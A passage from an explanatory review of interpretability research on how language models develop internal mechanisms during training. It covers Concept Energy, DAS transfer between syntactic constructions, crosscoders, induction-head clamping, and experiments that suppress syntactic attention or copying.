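Concept Energy = engagement for the concept − engagement for a control with random labels

A random subspace with 10 of 1,000 dimensions would capture 1% of the sensitivity on average. A subspace of the same size that captures 4% has an engagement of 2. The control gives each word an arbitrary label to discount what a probe could achieve by memorising words.

Wang and colleagues tested 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of them in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B, but nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. When the researchers instead used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came before the probe's steepest rise for only four concepts in each model, at about the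 same time for five and later for three. The order again depends on how one defines the event. Wang and colleagues also warn that Concept Energy does not show that the model uses a concept.

### One direction for two constructions

Desai and Nair avoided the problem with probes by using DAS, which finds directions that change the network's answer. They followed a small transformer as it trained on up to 100 million tokens of text suited to children. At 19 checkpoints, they learned one direction from questions ("Who did the teacher like?") and another from topicalised sentences ("The author, the teacher liked"), then tested each direction on both constructions. They repeated each search at least six times but studied only one model.

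They measured effects with the log odds ratio, as in Boguraev and colleagues' experiments, and took the largest effect in any layer. Based on earlier results, they treated values of 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate and values above 8 as strong. The effects were close to zero after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million, and some began to exceed 8 after about 50 million. The table shows the effects at 100 million tokens.

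| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalised sentences | 7.82 | 9.79 |

All four effects grew steadily throughout this period. The results showed no stage at which the model had a strong direction for each construction but no transfer between them. This counts against the possibility that two mechanisms matured separately and merged later. It is weaker evidence that the constructions developed through one direction, because effects of every kind can grow as a model becomes more confident in its answers. Desai and Nair did not report results for an unrelated task, such as subject-verb agreement, that would show how much of the growth was general.

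Dividing each transfer effect by the effect of the tested construction's own direction removes some of this general growth. At 100 million tokens, the direction from topicalised sentences, tested on questions, had 74% of the effect of the questions' own direction (7.82/10.56). The direction from questions, tested on topicalised sentences, had 63% of the effect of the topicalised sentences' own direction (6.21/9.79). If this proportion rises during training, the constructions are coming to share more of their internal representations, and if it falls, they are separating.

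Desai and Nair had expected stronger transfer from questions, which are common in speech to children, than from topicalised sentences, which are almost absent from it. They found the opposite throughout the first 100 million tokens, by an average of 0.57. They suggest that the training data contains enough questions for the model to develop a representation specific to them, while it has to use a more general one for topicalised sentences. It is unclear whether the difference lasts. According to the study's text, it disappears as training repeats the same data, but according to a figure caption, it persists and slightly increases.

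The directions were also sensitive to particular words. Effects were 0.67 larger when the training and test sentences both had animate fillers or both had inanimate ones. Staying within one construction made them 1.33 larger on average, about twice as much. Part of that difference may come from punctuation, which the researchers list as a possible confound. A direction learned from questions makes a question mark more likely than "him", but topicalised sentences end in a full stop. The researchers conclude that the model learns a shared representation that is still specific to items and constructions.

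### One dictionary for several checkpoints

DAS can only follow a variable that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features from a network's activity, in which a few active features account for the activity on any one token. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, they get separate dictionaries, and no entry in one has an obvious counterpart in another. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the activity of three checkpoints on the same token, it calculates

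f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

Reconstruction of xᵢ = Dᵢf + dᵢ

The list f contains the activity of each feature. The matrix Dᵢ contains a direction vector for each feature in checkpoint i, and this vector can shrink to zero if the checkpoint lacks that feature. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises active features, so that few are active at once.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with about 16,000 features on the middle layers of three language models. To find out when each feature mattered, they estimated how much setting it to zero would harm subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, and calculated

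Relative effect at checkpoint i = |effect at i| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

The table shows some features of Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
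| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word pieces tended to fade, while features for grammatical classes emerged or grew stronger. Many of the most important features persisted from 4 billion tokens to the end of training, but others appeared or vanished in that period, even though accuracy on agreement had already levelled off above 90%. As with Xu's induction heads, the way the network produced its answers changed while its score stayed stable. The feature for "man" mattered early and late but hardly at all in between, so a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would have counted it as persistent.

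The team also applied the method to BLOOM, the multilingual family that Riemenschneider and Frank studied. They found the ten features with the largest effect on agreement in each of six languages and counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens and fell slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 55 billion. It was much higher at 341 billion, especially for languages in Latin script, though accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared less with the other languages, and the features Hindi did share were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

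Bayazit and colleagues describe this as language-specific features merging into multilingual ones, but as with Riemenschneider and Frank's results, the multilingual features could also have replaced the language-specific ones. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token, shared across all checkpoints, so it cannot represent a feature that gradually changes what it responds to. If a feature for English relative pronouns slowly widened to cover French ones, the crosscoder would probably show an English feature fading and a bilingual feature emerging, just as it would if the network had discarded the first and built the second from nothing.

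## Intervening while the network learns

To test whether an ability needed a mechanism in order to develop, researchers have to change the mechanism during training and see what the network then learns. Checkpoints show only when the mechanism appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating, or disabling, an induction head in a finished model shows just that the model needs the head at that checkpoint.

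A finished network may depend on a part that it did not need for learning. Disabling one attention head after training may ruin an ability, even though a network trained without that head might have used another one. A network can also need a part only while it is learning. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) cites research on image networks in which neurons that respond selectively to one class are necessary only early in training. Ablating these neurons in the finished network would not reveal their role.

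The basic measurement is

Delay in B = step at which B reaches a chosen score with the mechanism blocked − step at which B reaches it after an equally strong but unrelated change

The unrelated change is necessary because almost any interference with training slows learning. Researchers can also make the mechanism easier to form or supply it ready-made. An ability that depends on the mechanism should then appear earlier.

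### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. The team warned that both changes might have a common cause, such as the network learning to combine its layers.

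They then changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. An induction head has to find positions by the token that came just before them, so a head in an earlier layer normally has to copy that information forward. The modified models mixed neighbouring keys instead:

New key at position j = w · (key at j) + (1 − w) · (key at j − 1)

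Each head learned its own w between 0 and 1. When w is close to 0, each position has the key of the previous token, and a single layer is enough for induction.

With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The one-layer result counts against the suggested common cause, since those models have no second attention layer to combine with the first. But easy access to the previous token may help with more than induction, and making one way to learn in context easier cannot show that it is the only way. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but were cautious about extending this to large models.

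### Why several smooth processes can produce a sudden drop

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked what delays these heads and why they then form so abruptly. They started with a toy model that learns three lists of numbers, a, b and c, whose products must match a target:

Loss = ½ × sum over all i, j, k of (target aᵢbⱼcₖ − learned aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

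If each list has a single number and the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and training changes a at the rate (1 − abc) · bc. Each of a, b and c therefore hardly changes while the other two are small. Suppose every number that training can adjust starts at 0.1.

| | Initial rate of change of a | Time until abc reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three learn | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| c fixed at 1 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
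| b and c fixed at 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

In the first two cases, the loss stays nearly level and then drops quickly. In the third, *a* closes a constant proportion of the remaining gap per unit of time, so the loss declines exponentially from the start. Singh and colleagues found the same curve shapes with full lists. A sudden improvement may therefore come from several parts that would each develop smoothly if the others were already in place.

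### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

To apply this idea to a transformer, Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on sequences such as "image A, label 0, image B, label 1, image A". The images were handwritten characters, and the network had to give the last image's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and then improved abruptly to nearly 100%.

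The circuit works in three steps. The first layer links each label to the image before it. A head in the second layer then matches the last image to the right label and copies that label to the output. The team clamped these steps, which means that throughout training they replaced part of the network's activity with what a perfect mechanism would produce, while the rest of the network learned as usual.

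| Clamped throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three jobs | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
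| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The drop became smooth or nearly smooth only when a single job remained, as in the toy model. Copying turned out to be one of the three interacting parts, although earlier work had focused on how the circuit finds the right token and often assumed that copying was easy.

The team also used clamping to explain why changes to the data delayed the circuit. Adding more kinds of character slowed only matching, while adding more labels slowed only copying. When the team clamped just the first layer and let the whole induction head develop, both changes slowed learning, so this test could not separate their causes.

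Making the same corrections at saved checkpoints was less informative. Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching at each checkpoint from an ordinary run and measured the loss. Copying seemed to develop suddenly even with the matching corrected, because in ordinary training it improves slowly until matching works.

Freezing the weights of a trained first layer did not work well as a clamp. Learning was much faster when the frozen weights came from a network with the same random starting weights than when they came from one with different starting weights. Both first layers performed their task, but they probably encoded the information along different directions, much as wirings 2 and 3 of the two-unit network do. So the researchers clamped activity instead.

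They also compared what the network needs to learn the task with what it needs to perform it. Disabling any one of the eight second-layer heads in the finished network lowered accuracy by at most about 1%. When they trained networks with only one of these heads active, every head could learn the task, but more slowly. The extra heads were unnecessary for the ability but helped the network learn it quickly, which disabling heads in the finished network could not have shown. Extra parts do not always speed up learning, however. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a model to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which formed the induction head. Removing the other 16 during training slightly sped up the head's formation.

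### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues blocked a mechanism instead of supplying one. In BERT, which predicts hidden words, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT processes "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". The team calls this specialisation syntactic attention structure. They measured it by choosing the best head for each relation and counting how often that head gave its highest attention weight to the right word.

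This structure emerged abruptly at around 20,000 steps, and accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair rose sharply soon afterwards. Yet across 25 BERT models with different random seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with grammar accuracy. The order of events suggested a dependence that the differences between models did not support, so the researchers intervened by changing the loss:

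New loss = original loss + λ × total attention between grammatically related words

For each pair of words, they took the highest attention weight from any head in each direction and added the two. A positive λ suppresses the structure, and a negative λ encourages it. These are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Language tasks after fine-tuning | Grammar accuracy |
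|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

Worse overall performance doesn't fully explain the lower grammar accuracy, because encouraging the structure damaged the other two scores more than suppressing it did but left grammar accuracy unchanged. The average score doesn't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. Guessing gives 50%, and the suppressed models kept 17 of the 24 percentage points that ordinary models gained above that. The researchers also note that the models eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

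One such route appeared at about step 6,000, before the structure forms in ordinary models, when the suppressed models' loss began to fall steeply. The suppressed models' predictions improved first where long stretches of surrounding text were available, and their attention depended less on how close a word was. The team suggests that these models were relying on the meaning of distant words instead of local grammar.

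The length of the suppression affected how quickly the structure formed afterwards. After 3,000 steps of suppression, it formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary models, though the advantage in loss was no longer significant after longer training. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, until there was no clear jump. Ending the suppression while the alternative strategy was forming produced the worst models. According to an appendix to the study, the model learns the suppressed behaviours as soon as it is allowed to, but the study's results support this only for brief suppression.

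The penalty may also have affected more than grammar. Related words are often close together, so discouraging attention between them probably discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something closely associated with the structure they measured could be the true cause. A useful control would penalise attention between unrelated words that are equally close.

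### Blocking copying and testing a second ability

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* applies this method to two abilities that many researchers had traced to the same induction heads. One is repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. The other is inferring a task from examples when the answer is not in the prompt, such as answering "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one, the copy-suppressed model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had occurred together earlier in the text, since an induction head could predict it. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. They trained a third model for only 5,000 steps, excluding the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the random-exclusion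 model with 93.5% and the copy-suppressed model with 13.3%. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens the researchers excluded, not how many. At the end of training, the copy-suppressed model's accuracy was still 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

The second ability still developed in the suppressed model. Average accuracy on 34 tasks was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the suppressed one. In some tasks, however, the right answer often appeared among the examples, so a model could succeed by copying it. With those examples excluded, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the suppressed model 22.1%, and the ability emerged at about the same time in both.

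The choice of test mattered most on three tasks about whole sentences. With ordinary prompts, suppressing copying seemed to reduce performance from 39.2% to 9.4%. When the answer was not among the examples, the model with copying suppressed scored 18.1%, compared with 4.7% for the model without suppression. The first comparison alone would have suggested that both abilities developed through copying, but its test of the second ability also partly tested the first.

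The researchers also found that the jump Olsson and colleagues reported came from a measure that mainly tracked copying. When they applied this measure only to tokens that copying could not predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement.

Function-vector heads still formed in the suppressed model and still mattered for the second ability. Yin and Steinhardt left open whether function-vector heads need induction heads to develop. Evidently they do not need the usual burst of strong induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads put over 80% of their attention on the token an induction head would attend to, compared with one head in the suppressed model.

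But the block was incomplete, so weak induction could still have served as a starting point. Some of that induction may come from the random starting weights. When the researchers gave an untrained model information about previous tokens from a partly trained one, the highest share of attention on the correct token rose from 7.6% to 12.2%.

The intervention removed the benefit of copying and also penalised it. Wherever a token had occurred before and its successor still counted towards the loss, the earlier successor was the wrong answer. This fits the finding that six of the ten heads with the strongest induction pattern made the copied token less likely. The suppressed model's lead when the answer was missing from the examples may therefore come from ignoring wrong answers in the prompt rather than from learning the tasks better. The main comparison used one seed, although two further runs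 and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Reading the result for two abilities

If A and B develop through one representation, blocking it should delay both. Each possible outcome also has a rival explanation.

| Effect of the block | What it suggests | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delays A and B | Both need the representation to develop normally | The block slows learning in general |
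| Delays only A | B can develop without it | Enough of the representation survived for B |
| Delays neither | Neither needs it | The block failed, or a backup took over at once |

Even when ability B appears on time, the experiment shows only that B can develop without the blocked representation. B might still develop through that representation in ordinary training, with the network using a substitute only when it is blocked. Researchers can look for this by comparing how B works in the blocked and ordinary networks. A different circuit or direction in the blocked network would suggest a substitute. Finding the same mechanism in both would leave the question open, because the two networks could have developed it in different ways.

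Two abilities can also share part of a network and still compete. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on images whose labels stayed the same throughout training. The networks first learned to read the answer from the matching image-label pair in the sequence. Later they switched to remembering each image's label and picking it out from the labels present. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, but each needed the first layer to behave differently. The team reports that the first strategy could emerge quickly only because the second was slowly developing, and that the second then displaced it. Blocking the shared layer should harm both strategies, whereas blocking a part that only one uses could either slow the other or let it last longer.

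Interventions can lead a network to learn solutions it would not learn in ordinary training. When the 2024 clamping experiment forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Clamping can also have unintended side effects. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

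Varying the strength of an intervention gives more information than a single block. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that Wang and Murfet (2026) could accelerate, delay or prevent induction in a model of three million parameters by changing how much individual tokens counted in training. If B appeared earlier or later with the induction heads each time, while the timing of unrelated abilities didn't change, a general slowdown would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers who add practice instead of blocking it need a control with extra ordinary training, as in transfer experiments. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares exercises in forward and backward copying with ordinary text that takes the same amount of computation.

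Such series of experiments are easy to run only on small networks. A standard run in the clamping study took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, while each full run of the billion-parameter copying experiment needed tens of billions of tokens. Clamped networks often learn in fewer steps, which saves some computation. Nobody has yet shown that the three-part account of induction heads holds in a large language model.
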